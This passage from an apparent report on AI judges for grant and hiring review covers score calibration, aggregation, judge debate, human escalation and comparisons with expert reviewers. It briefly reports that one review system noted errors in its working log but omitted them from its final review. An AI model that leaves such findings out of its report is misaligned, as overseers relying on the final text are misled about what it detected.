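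Anchors remove only part of the error. The typical error of Sunkavalli's judges was 191 points with no correction, 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The first ten anchors produced most of the improvement, but most of the error remained even with 100, because subtracting a judge's average severity doesn't correct its odd grades for particular essays.

The correction had a larger effect on pass/fail decisions at a pass mark of 600. For one strict judge, wrong fails dropped from 56% of all the essays to 10%, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still wrongly passed or failed. Some of these may be errors in the human scores, which came from websites that mark practice essays.

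A judge may also be harsher at some levels of quality than at others. On two of four sets of English essays, the judges were more severe on strong essays than on weak ones, and shifting every score by the same amount can't correct that. Stretching the scale as well as shifting it reduced the typical error on the Brazilian essays to 154 points, but the improvement over shifting alone was too small to be sure of.

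Anchors can also be used in the weekly check for a change of model. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points. Regrading 20 anchors would usually have revealed four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied, but the smallest change, 19 points, would have required about 100 anchors.

### Mean, median and geometric median

Once the grades are on one scale, the simplest way to combine them is to take the mean. This is the best choice when the judges' errors are ordinary noise, but one absurd grade can move the mean a long way. For example, models sometimes return an answer that software can't read, and some systems then record a zero. If three judges give 4, 4 and 0, the mean is 2.7 and the median is 4.

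*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) found unreadable answers in an average of 0.6% of cases in one set of tests and 3.4% in another, where the smallest model failed a third of the time on some material. Its method extends the median to several criteria. It treats each judge's grades as a point, with one dimension for each criterion, and looks for the geometric median, which is the position with the smallest total distance to all the points.

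The calculation starts at the mean. It weights each judge by 1 divided by the distance between its point and the current position, so judges far from the rest have less influence. It then moves to the weighted mean and repeats these steps until the position stops changing. This also reduces the influence of judges that give unusual combinations of grades. If most judges give a proposal about 2.5 out of 5 for both originality and feasibility, a judge that gives 0 and 5 is about 2.5 points from them on each criterion, but about 3.5 points away when the distance is measured across both.

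To test the method, the researchers corrupted up to half of the grades. When the false grades were random extremes, the geometric median had about 19% less error than the mean. Its advantage was far greater when the false grades were enormous numbers, but that matters less in practice because a simple check can reject a grade of 900 on a six-point scale. A program can also ask the model again if its answer is unreadable. The method works only when most of the judges are reliable, so it fails if two out of three are faulty.

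The median's resistance to outliers is dangerous when the outlier is right. Suppose three judges give a proposal for a clinical trial 7, 7 and 2. The median is 7, the same as if all three had given a 7. The third judge may have detected that the trial has no control group, a fatal flaw that the other two missed, or it may have misread a table.

The mean of 5.3 does reflect the low grade, but a very different proposal with grades of 6, 5 and 5 would have the same mean. No formula can determine from the three numbers alone whether the judge who gave the 2 found a real problem or made a mistake. A person can often find out by checking that judge's written reason against the proposal.

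### Giving better judges more weight

A funder that has trusted grades can give more weight to the judges that match them best. Without trusted grades, it has to estimate reliability from the judges' own verdicts. BT-sigma, a method that Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, developed for pairwise comparisons, does this by adding one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model. If *q* is the quality of a text (the logarithm of its Bradley–Terry strength), the probability that judge *k* prefers text *i* to text *j* is

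1 / (1 + e^(−(q_i − q_j)/σ_k))

A small σ means the judge separates good texts from bad ones sharply. If two proposals differ in quality by 1, a judge with a σ of 0.5 should prefer the better one 88% of the time, but a judge with a σ of 2 should prefer it only 62% of the time.

Each judge compares every pair in both orders and gives a probability each time. The software averages the probabilities from the two orders to reduce position bias, then searches for the qualities and σ values that best fit all the probabilities. A judge whose preferences are often circular gets a large σ, which reduces its influence on the ranking.

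On summaries of news articles, eight small models combined with BT-sigma had a rank correlation of 0.505 with human scores, compared with 0.494 when all eight had equal weight. The best of the eight, Google's Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504 alone, so the other seven added almost nothing. BT-sigma is still useful because it did about as well as the best judge without needing human scores to identify it.

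BT-sigma gives more influence to consistent judges, even if they are consistently wrong. A judge that always prefers the longer text would never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so it would get a small σ and a lot of influence. Qian, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by most of the judges may remain in the final ranking. BT-sigma also needs the models' internal probabilities, which suppliers of closed models don't provide.

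Dawid–Skene, an older method, has a similar problem. It starts from the majority's verdicts, uses them to estimate how often each judge errs, revises the verdicts using those rates, and repeats. If most judges make the same mistake, their agreement makes them look reliable. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* warns that methods which assume independent judges can produce confident but wrong answers. In Kohli's tests, neither Dawid–Skene nor weighting by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and independent judges.

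Newer methods try to model what the judges have in common. *From Many Voices to One* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2025) presents CARE, which separates the quality of a text from other influences on the grades, such as its length. According to Kohli, CARE reduced error by up to 25%. However, a method that uses only the grades can't easily distinguish quality from a bias that all the judges share.

### Discussion between judges

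Human grant panels usually discuss proposals before scoring them, and models can do the same by reading one another's arguments and grading again. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with panels of three or seven models. The judges read a debate about a scientific or technical claim, then either voted or discussed it. The researchers had given each judge a true or false belief about the topic, so that every panel started with a narrow majority on one side.

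When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to discuss until they agreed, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, while simple voting reached 53.8%. In these discussions, 53.8% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority. When agreement wasn't required, minority judges dropped correct answers at least as often as wrong ones.

Mixed panels did better. When seven judges came from several models and had different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly change final accuracy under any method.

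Planted beliefs make this test artificial, and judges that had only read a proposal might correct one another more easily. But Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) planted no beliefs in *SLMJury*, and debate still lowered accuracy in every arrangement they tried. Their judges were small models that marked answers against a key. A majority vote among three of the best models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best model alone.

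Discussion also does little to improve human judgments. In the human groups that Carro and colleagues studied, accuracy was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. Earlier studies cited in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that discussion reduced disagreement between reviewers without making the final score more reliable.

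Discussion can therefore hide a split without resolving it. A funder that lets its judges discuss applications should keep the grades they gave beforehand.

### Sending disagreements to people

Those first grades are valuable because a divided panel is more likely to be wrong. Kohli's figures for the first test, grouped by how many of the nine judges backed the winning answer, show how much more likely:

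| Judges who gave the winning answer | Items | Panel correct |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 319 | 91% |
| 8 | 178 | 79% |
| 7 | 159 | 65% |
| 6 | 176 | 61% |
| 5 or fewer | 168 | 47% |

The panel made 280 errors. If people had reviewed the 344 items (34% of the total) on which no more than six judges agreed, and had decided every one correctly, they would have corrected 157 of those errors (56%). The same number of items chosen at random would have contained about 34% of the errors.

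A funder could send an application to a human reviewer when the judges put it on different sides of the cut-off, or when their grades differ by more than, say, three points. The proposal graded 7, 7 and 2 would qualify. The funder has to correct for each judge's severity first, because otherwise a strict judge's low grades will look like disagreement. The reviewer should also see each judge's reasons, and check the dissenting judge's claim against the proposal before looking at the average.

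Another model is a poor substitute for that reader. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a system that passed a decision model's least confident verdicts to an inexpensive language model. The system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight.

This approach can't detect errors that all the judges share, because those errors produce no disagreement. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. If their errors had been independent, judges with the same error rates would almost never have all given the same wrong answer. If a funder's reviewers read only disputed applications, they will miss every mistake of this kind, including good proposals that all the judges reject for the same bad reason.

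The funder therefore also needs people to read a random sample of the unanimous rejections. Suppose the judges unanimously reject 300 applications and are wrong about 27 of them, roughly the error rate on Kohli's unanimous items. A random sample of 30 would contain two or three of the mistakes on average, and would miss them all about one time in 20. If the readers find several, they should read the other 270 before the rejections go out.

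## How far model grades agree with expert reviewers

People can find mistakes in a sample of rejections only if they can recognise a good application, and expert reviewers often disagree about which applications are good. A model's agreement with reviewers therefore means little without a measure of how closely the reviewers agree with each other.

### How closely reviewers agree

The most discouraging result comes from an experiment that copied NIH's review process. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) compared the ratings and critiques that 43 reviewers gave to the same set of 25 applications. They found no agreement about quality in either, and reviewers differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a rating. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on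 the research it proposed.

But NIH had funded all 25 applications, so most of them were probably good. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, explain why this matters. The reliability of a single review is

B / (B + W)

where B is the variance in scores that comes from differences between applications, and W is the variance among reviews of the same application. It is also the correlation to expect between two reviewers' scores. If B is 1 and W is 2, the reliability is 0.33. Among funded applications alone, B might be only 0.1, and the reliability falls to 0.05 even though the reviewers are no more erratic than before.

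Across the full range of applications, Erosheva and colleagues estimate the reliability of a single review at 0.34 for NIH and 0.37 for the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Averaging three reviews raises these to 0.61 and 0.64, respectively. When they kept only the best two thirds of the NIH applications, the estimate fell to zero. That drop is partly artificial, because they selected those applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. Still, reviewers seem much better at telling strong applications from weak ones than at ranking the strong ones, which are the ones competing for funding.

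*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) similarly found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81% to 82% of the poorer cases, but in only 33% to 35% of the best ones. The scale explains part of this gap, since the unfundable range of scores was about three times as wide as the fundable range.

Other estimates are lower. Jerrim and de Vries (2020), in *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?*, found a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers of about 4,000 applications to Britain's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). The largest recent study is by Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, who analysed almost 90,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. If *r* is the reliability of one review, the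 average of *n* reviews has a reliability of

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

By this formula, the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. They had between 3 and 5 on average.

Most of the disagreement comes from how particular reviewers judge particular applications, rather than from some reviewers being harsher overall. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that removing differences in severity would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Anchor applications, which help a good deal with model judges, would therefore do little for these human reviewers. Reviewers selected for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than others, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

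Reviewers can also give similar scores without being reliable. At the Foundation Dam, one of the four funders, scores for the same application differed less than at the other three, yet reliability was the lowest. The scores covered such a narrow range that even small differences between reviewers could change the ranking. A narrow range may also help explain why *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among reviewers in a European fellowship programme, where most proposals were strong.

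Members of a panel usually agree more, but this can be misleading because separate panels may still disagree. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no more agreement than chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers and 0.67 within panels after discussion, but −0.05 between panels that had discussed the same applications. A model that matched one panel perfectly would therefore have failed to match the others.

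### The best model in the UKRI study

The 2,267 applications that Thelwall and colleagues gave to their models came from four open calls in 2023, two run by the ESRC and two by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Reviewers scored each application from 1 to 6. After seeing the reviewers' scores and comments, panel members gave each shortlisted application a preliminary score from 0 to 10.

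Unlike the human reviewers, the models received only the sections on the project's vision and approach, but they were still told to consider the team, the ethics and the budget. UKRI also kept the data in a secure system without internet access, so the researchers could use only downloadable models.

Gemma 3 27B did best, with its scores averaged over ten prompts. These are the mean rank correlations across the four calls:

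| Comparison | Reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Model and the average human score | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Model and one person's score | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One person's score and another's | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The model agrees with individual reviewers slightly less than they agree with each other. Its scores correlate at 0.19 with a single reviewer's, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers. The model's correlation with the average reviewer score is higher, at 0.26, but an average contains less noise than a single score and is easier to match. Comparing 0.26 with 0.24 therefore makes the model look better than a human reviewer when it is slightly worse.

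The gap is much wider for panel members. In one ESRC call, the model's correlation with individual panel members averaged 0.08. The gap is wider partly because panel members had all read the same reviews before scoring, and the model was not given them. The panel scores also cover only shortlisted applications, and the narrower range makes any correlation harder to find.

The smaller Gemma models generally did worse, as did DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, which reason step by step before answering. Those two ran slowly on UKRI's system, so the researchers gave them five prompts instead of ten.

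### Comparing the model with a single reviewer

A reviewer's score is noisy, so even a perfect judge would correlate only weakly with it. To account for this, one can estimate how well the model and a single reviewer would each match a *consensus*, the average score a very large number of similar reviewers would give.

Suppose each reviewer's score is the consensus plus an error of the reviewer's own. Two reviewers then resemble each other only because each resembles the consensus. If *c* is the correlation between one reviewer and the consensus, the correlation between two reviewers is *c* × *c*. The UKRI figure, before rounding, is 0.242, so

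c = √0.242 ≈ 0.49

If *m* is the correlation between the model and the consensus, the correlation between the model and one reviewer is *m* × *c*. That figure was 0.186, so

m = 0.186 / √0.242 ≈ 0.38

Measured this way, the model's grades correlate with the consensus at 0.38 and a single reviewer's at 0.49. These correlations are fairly steady across the four calls, ranging from 0.36 to 0.40 for the model and from 0.44 to 0.55 for a reviewer. The average of three reviewers should correlate with the consensus at about 0.70, and so with the model at 0.38 × 0.70, or about 0.27. This is close to the study's main result, a correlation of 0.26.

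By the same reasoning, the model's ranking is about as informative as half a reviewer. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that a model might replace one of the three reviewers in the first stage. Two reviewers and the model, suitably weighted, would match the consensus at about 0.67, compared with 0.70 for three reviewers and 0.62 for two. The funder would need a third fewer reviews at that stage and lose little accuracy.

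The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Reviewers make their errors independently. If they share a prejudice, it becomes part of the consensus, and a model can do well by sharing it.
- The model's errors have nothing to do with any individual reviewer's errors.
- Rank correlations behave like ordinary correlations, which is only roughly true.

The model's 0.38 is probably too low for applications it can read in full. It is an average over ten prompts, while each reviewer gave one score, but the comparison seems fair because extra runs cost so little. For panel members, the same arithmetic gives 0.23 for the model and 0.62 for one person. Those figures are much less trustworthy, because panel members who have read the same reviews don't make independent errors.

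### How many winners a model would remove

These correlations can replace the invented figures in the earlier example of triage, with 500 applications and 100 awards. Suppose the awards go to the applications with the highest average from three reviewers. If the scores follow bell curves and the correlations match UKRI's, removing 50 or 250 applications before the reviews would have about these results:

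| Who chooses the applications to remove | Winners lost if 50 go | Winners lost if 250 go |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10 | 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 | 35 |
| One additional reviewer | 3 | 30 |

Removing a tenth of the applications would eliminate few winners, and a human check like La Caixa's could save some of those. The true loss might be even smaller if models, like people, are better at recognising weak applications than at ranking strong ones. Removing half, as CRANE did, would eliminate about a third of the winners. A single human reader removing as many would do only slightly better.

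However, which applications win depends heavily on who reviews them. If three different reviewers had scored the same 500 applications, only a little over 40 of the 100 winners would have won again. Many of the winners that the model removed could just as easily have lost with different reviewers. This makes their removal less worrying for the funder, but it doesn't make the model's choices any better.

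### Swedish fellowships and time on instruments

The model did no better in Sweden. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* covers 142 medical fellowship applications. The highest correlation between a model's scores and the experts' was 0.33, again for Gemma 3 27B, using only titles and summaries. In 26 cases, two expert panels had scored the same application, and their scores correlated at 0.62. Converting these figures as before gives about 0.42 for the model and 0.79 for a panel.

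With only 26 cases, the correlation between panels could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81. A panel's score should also be more reliable than one person's, so this is a harder test than the one at UKRI. The experts probably had information that the models lacked. They were judging people as well as projects in a small national field, while the researchers had removed the applicants' personal details from the text given to the models.

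The results from Oak Ridge look far better. Ding and colleagues compared the model's ranking with the human one for each round of proposals. The correlations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, and many were around 0.6. This task might be easier because the proposals were only two pages long, each instrument serves a fairly narrow kind of research, and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared every pair.

The way the researchers broke ties raised the correlations. They put proposals with the same human score in the model's order, and proposals with the same model score in the human order. If reviewers gave four proposals the same score, for example, the human ranking of those four would copy the model's, and the two would agree perfectly even though the reviewers had expressed no preference. The size of the effect depends on the number of ties, and there could have been quite a few, since each proposal had at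 most three reviewers.

Ding and colleagues also report that the correlation was at least 0.5 in every round after they excluded the 10% of proposals on which the rankings differed most. This shows that a small number of proposals caused much of the disagreement, and a committee would want to look at those again. It is not further evidence of accuracy, because excluding the worst disagreements would improve any correlation.

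### Screening in India and checking forms in Portugal

Two other studies test narrower tasks than judging quality. In India, Nagarajappa and colleagues tested whether software could pick out proposals that fitted the themes of a national funding call, working mainly from each proposal's stated objectives. A selection committee had chosen 323 of the 959 proposals for expert review. The researchers compared a language model with a much older method that searches for words from a list people wrote for the call.

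| Result | Keyword method | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's choices kept | 255 | 148 |
| Committee's choices missed | 68 | 175 |
| Committee's rejections kept | 115 | 96 |
| Kappa with the committee | 0.59 | 0.33 |

The model missed 175 proposals, more than half of those the committee wanted experts to read. This serious failure may not be typical of language models. The researchers don't name the model, and some of the misses may come from fixed rules they added, which excluded any proposal containing certain phrases. Their keyword lists were also specific to this call, so another call would need new ones.

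The comparison is still a useful warning to funders who might assume that the more sophisticated tool is safer. A simple keyword search is worth running alongside a model for this kind of check. If the Indian programme had rejected only the 495 proposals that both methods excluded, it would have missed at most 68 of the committee's choices, and the committee would have had 464 proposals to read instead of 959.

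In Portugal, Marques and colleagues tested GPT-4o on applications from small companies that wanted to expand abroad. One task was to decide which of a company's planned activities were eligible and whether each counted as marketing or organisational. On 764 past applications that officials had handled without AI, the model agreed with the officials about 70% of the time and with the applicants' own labels more often. A model that tends to accept an applicant's description is a poor check on it, although the officials may sometimes have been wrong.

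The same study suggests that agreement can rise because officials work from the model's text. The model also wrote summaries of the applications, and on 50 past applications these had an average similarity of 0.77 to summaries that officials had written on their own, where 1 is the maximum. In the next call, officials could work from the model's summaries, and the similarity rose to 0.99 across 11 applications. The officials had probably kept most of what the model wrote, so the rise doesn't show that the model had become more accurate. Marques and colleagues see it as a sign that the tool helps officials to standardise their work, which may well be true.

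The home energy scheme is different because many of its questions have a correct answer, such as whether an invoice matches the amount on the claim form. Marques and colleagues checked about 7,000 items from 200 applications and found that 88% of the model's outputs were correct, with few serious errors. A funder could reasonably trust a model with this sort of checking long before trusting one to judge originality.

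### What newer models could change

The UKRI and Swedish studies used small and medium-sized open-weight models, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also old. These results are therefore weak evidence of how a current leading model would perform, and not a good reason for a funder to adopt or reject one.

Confidentiality makes newer models hard to test. Funders seldom release rejected proposals or reviewers' scores, and they may forbid sending them to a commercial supplier. Plans for the project behind the UKRI study include simulating the use of model scores in the review process and studying the effects on equality and diversity, according to the University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*

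Noise in the human scores limits how closely any model can match them. With reviewers like UKRI's, a model that matched the consensus perfectly would correlate at only 0.49 with a single reviewer and 0.70 with the average of three. Gemma's correlation of 0.26 could improve considerably, but a supplier that reports 0.9 on similar data should have to explain how. The model may have had access to the results, or the reviewers may have seen its output before they scored.

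### Whether models should aim to match reviewers

Erosheva and colleagues point out that grant review has no accepted gold standard, so all these studies measure models against human decisions. Thelwall and colleagues call the average reviewer score the best available approximation to the right answer.

Another way to check grades is to see which projects succeed. But *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* found that reviewers' scores are a poor guide to what a grant will produce. Reviewers may judge badly, or productivity may be a bad measure of what they are judging. A vaccine project may be an excellent idea and still fail because of unforeseeable side effects. Counting publications also tends to undervalue work that is unusual or especially careful. And since only funded projects have results, the comparison leaves out most of the weak proposals,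 which reviewers find easiest to recognise.

At Oak Ridge, Ding and colleagues measured how highly the model and the reviewers each ranked the proposals that led to publications. On one instrument, the model's ranking scored 0.48 and the reviewers' ranking scored 0.47, while a ranking unrelated to publications would score about 0.5.

A model that matches reviewers' scores can also copy their biases. The Swedish applications are well known because Wennerås and Wold found in 1997 that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same scores. A model that reproduced those scores exactly would have correlated perfectly with the reviewers and reproduced their bias. The models in the newer study were not given the applicants' personal details, so some of their disagreement with the experts might reflect less bias, though the study did not test this.

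Some disagreement among reviewers is also worth keeping. Hesselberg and colleagues note that reviewers who agree closely may be too similar to catch each other's oversights. A proposal graded 6, 6 and 2 may contain an important idea that a reviewer from a rival school of thought disliked. A model trained to predict the average grade would rank it below a proposal that all three graded 5.

A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that a model is a bad judge. If the reviewers' consensus had a correlation of 0.6 with proposals' true merit, even a model that measured merit perfectly would correlate at only about 0.42 with the average of three reviewers. But a mediocre judge could easily produce the same figure. Nothing in these studies suggests that the models detected merit that the reviewers had missed, so for now the simpler explanation is that the models were worse at judging merit.

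A funder can test whether a model detects something that expert reviewers miss by sending applications on which they disagree to new reviewers. For example, it could choose 40 applications that the original reviewers scored low and the model ranked high, and tell the new reviewers neither result. The scores will probably rise even if the model is useless, because an unusually low score is often partly bad luck. The funder therefore also needs the new reviewers to score 40 applications that the original reviewers scored equally low and the model also ranked low. If scores rise more in the first group, the model has detected something that the original reviewers missed.

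## Misapplied criteria and ignored evidence

A low correlation with expert scores shows that a model grades differently from experts, but not why. The cause matters because it determines the fix. If an appendix never reached the model, for example, the funder has to correct its file conversion, and a better rubric won't help.

### Criteria read too literally or replaced by easier ones

The simplest mistake is looking for the expected words instead of the expected meaning. Privacy International, a campaign group in London, tested hiring software in January and February 2026. It opened free trial accounts on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, posted job descriptions from its past vacancies and had two of its staff apply.

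On Talenteria, employers can set knockout questions, which immediately reject any candidate who gives an unsatisfactory answer. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) lists the questions and replies. One question asked whether candidates had experience with office software, with the expected answer "Yes". The staff tried "Yeah", "I do - Microsoft Office" and "Not Microsoft Office, but yes other types". Most recruiters would accept all three. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, the main account of the tests, concludes that the knockout questions had significant limitations.

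Talenteria (2026) replied that these questions are mainly for strict requirements, such as a licence or permission to work in a country. These are much safer to check automatically, but the setup page did not explain this when Privacy International ran its tests.

A model can also apply a rubric exactly and still misjudge the quality the rubric is meant to measure. Under Purdue's rubric, graders judge whether applicants have a realistic understanding of the summer programme by checking for mentions of specific departments, faculty or training opportunities at Purdue. These mentions were chosen because they are easy to observe, but a student can copy a professor's name from the website without understanding the programme. The model would give credit for the name anyway, as would a human grader who followed the rubric strictly.

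*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on grading with rubrics, describes evidence that a list of criteria leads judges to ignore whatever is not on it. Suppose a rubric covers originality, feasibility and value for money, and a proposal includes a dangerous experiment. A human reviewer would probably mention the danger, but a model might give the proposal full marks. A funder can reduce this risk by adding an open question about serious problems outside the rubric and sending the answers to a person instead of scoring them.

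### One impression that colours every grade

A proposal with an exciting idea may get a 5 for originality and then a 5 for its budget, even though the budget doesn't add up. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have documented it in human raters since 1920.

It is hard to measure whether a judge assesses each criterion separately, because good applications tend to be good in several ways. In the test of 12 models on student essays, Sunkavalli found correlations of 0.48 to 0.79 between a model's scores on different criteria, but most of that reflected real differences between the essays. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to subtract the effects of each essay's general quality and each judge's severity, and then correlated the remainders. These should be nearly unrelated if a judge assesses every criterion separately. Their average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15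 for the best model to 0.49 for the worst.

It isn't clear whether people show a weaker halo effect than models. The same trained human raters had a halo of between 0 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed their scores alone, but between 0.36 and 0.59 when the analysis also included the models' scores. Sunkavalli concludes that halo figures from different studies cannot be compared. Comparing models within one analysis is more useful to a funder, which can test several models on its own applications and avoid those with the strongest halo.

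The halo effect is most harmful when the funder adds up the criterion scores. Purdue's six scores are supposed to measure different things, but if one strong impression raises all of them, adding them counts that impression six times.

### Evidence that never affects the grade

Sometimes the evidence never reaches the model. Grant applicants often present their timetable as an image, and *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* had to convert these charts into text tables before a model could use them. The Swedish study of medical fellowships left out all the figures. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in research papers, including some that a reviewer could detect only by looking at the figures. A judge that receives only text cannot find those errors. Staff can catch many such problems by comparing a few of the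 converted files with the originals.

It is harder to tell whether a model has used the text it did receive. Sandström and Thelwall gave their models each Swedish proposal twice, once as a title and summary and once with the main text added. Neither version gave clearly better agreement with the experts, though the highest correlation came from a title and summary alone. They conclude that the scores are "pattern-based guesses" and not evaluations in any meaningful sense.

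One possible explanation is that models have learned which topics and methods experts tend to value. A summary is enough to identify those, so pages of detail about the method might hardly affect the grade. Other explanations are less worrying. Applicants who write good proposals probably write good summaries too, and human experts might also give similar scores from summaries alone. With only 142 proposals, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the full text.

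Agreement with experts is therefore poor evidence that the models used the main text, though the result doesn't prove that they ignored it. Talenteria makes a similar unsupported inference when it lists among the benefits of AI that it "always processes the full CV text", because a model can process every word and still base its score on the first paragraph.

A funder can test whether the method section affects the grade by taking an old proposal and damaging only that section, for instance by deleting the control group from a clinical trial, while leaving the summary unchanged. If the grade stays the same over several runs, the method section probably isn't affecting it.

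### Claims without support and facts without a source

Privacy International also compared two CVs for each of its test candidates. Each candidate wrote a plain CV with their education and work history, then gave ChatGPT a list of their previous jobs and the full job advertisement and asked it to write another. The generated CVs left out the names of employers and universities that the candidates' own CVs included. Both platforms still scored the generated CVs higher.

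An employer can check whether someone worked at a named organisation, but can hardly check a general claim of relevant experience. The software therefore preferred the version with less evidence. Talenteria denies that it favours AI writing as such, and says a CV closely tailored to an advertisement may seem a better match because it contains more of the same terms. That is plausible, and the test can't rule it out because only the generated CVs were tailored. A third CV, written by the candidate and tailored to the job, would have helped separate the two explanations. Either way, repeating the employer's words is not evidence that someone can do the job. Applicants who know that software will grade them may also write to sway it.

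The platforms also gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the gaps were large enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. Privacy International had set the software to reject candidates who scored below 6, interview those between 6 and 9, and put forward those above 9 for job offers. These results come from two candidates and a free trial and may be out of date. Talenteria has since replaced its GPT-4-generation models with the GPT-5 family, drawn up more specific criteria for each job and let recruiters override the scores.

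A model can also cite evidence that isn't in the application. For example, a student might write that she helped at a robotics workshop, and the model's explanation might say that she founded it. Language models can produce confident but incorrect calculations as well. For this reason, the United Nations University prototype described in *AI-Assisted CV Screening* uses the model only to extract information such as a candidate's skills, and an ordinary program calculates the score.

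Written reasons can also leave out something the model detected. *ProReviewer* (2026) presents a system for reviewing research papers and reports that the system recorded some errors in its working log but left them out of its final review. A funder that keeps only the final text would conclude that the system had missed them.

### Grades bunched at the top

Models often give nearly everything a good grade, which can hide weaknesses. Sandström and Thelwall could not use a standard measure of agreement because their models tended to settle on one high score.

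Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, studied when this happens. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rate three groups on a scale from 1 to 5. The first was the chief executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500. The prompt gave only each executive's name and company, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. The second was short job applications that the same model had written at five levels of quality. The third was online workers who had typed out words from hard-to-read images.

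With ordinary labels, from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", the model gave almost all the executives a 3 or a 4. Rilke and Sliwka then told it to give a 1 to the worst fifth, a 2 to the next fifth and so on:

| Grade | Executives, ordinary labels | Executives, graded by fifths | Workers, graded by fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 22.3% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 3.4% | 17.3% |
| 3 | 60.6% | 49.3% | 15.8% |
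| 4 | 36.8% | 33.6% | 22.3% |
| 5 (highest) | 2.2% | 13.5% | 22.3% |

The instruction barely helped with the executives, but the model spread the workers' grades almost evenly. It had a real standard for the workers, because the prompt stated how many of ten images a worker had got right on one page, along with the average and spread for all workers. So the model can give low grades when it has clear grounds for them. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that it otherwise falls back on the polite tone of the texts it learned from. Managers rate their staff in much the same way.

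The workers' results are also the best evidence in favour of model judges. Human raters saw the same information and estimated each worker's score over all ten pages. When they knew that a higher rating meant a bigger bonus for the worker, they rated the worker about 10 points higher out of 100. The model's ratings didn't change. The model's ratings were also closer to the workers' actual scores, by about 9 points without a bonus and 13 points with one.

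The model did well because it treated one page as weak evidence. It rated a worker who got three out of ten right at about 36 rather than 30, because the average worker scored 42.5 and the page could have been unusually hard. A funder could use this ability wherever an application contains comparable figures. But applying most grant criteria is more like judging an executive than counting correct words, because nobody can say in advance what an average amount of originality looks like.

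### Planted flaws in six grant proposals

The most direct evidence on grant review comes from Thorne and colleagues, who inserted flaws into real proposals and tested whether a model detected them. They took six applications to the EPSRC from one university's computer science department, designed 42 flaws in six categories, and made a separate copy of a proposal for each flaw. One flaw cut a staff member's time from 40% to 1% without changing the total budget. Others removed the explanation of acronyms, deleted the evidence for a team member's skills, or replaced the research's intended beneficiaries with an irrelevant group.

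GPT-OSS-20B, a small downloadable model from OpenAI, reviewed the copies in three ways. In the single-pass method, it read the whole proposal with the guidelines and the funding call, which together often came to more than 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the section-by-section method, it reviewed four groups of sections separately, one of which combined the costs, facilities and core team. In the "Council of Personas" method, a chair merged the reviews of five personas.

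A review counted as finding a flaw only if it criticised the flaw or an obvious consequence of it. Three other models decided this by majority vote, and a check of 50 cases against a human's verdicts supported the method. Overall, the reviews found 21% of the flaws. The published counts give these rates, with a partial mention worth half:

| Type of flaw | Single pass | Section by section | Council |
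|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the funding call | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| Team's competence | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% |
| All flaws | 16% | 29% | 16% |

Reviewing by section found nearly twice as many flaws as the other methods, though some of the extra flaws may simply come from making more criticisms. It also gave steadier scores. Differences between proposals accounted for about half of the variation in its scores, compared with 14% for the single pass and 11% for the council. Its reviews were about 1.2 points harsher on a six-point scale, and it generated about five times as much text as the single pass.

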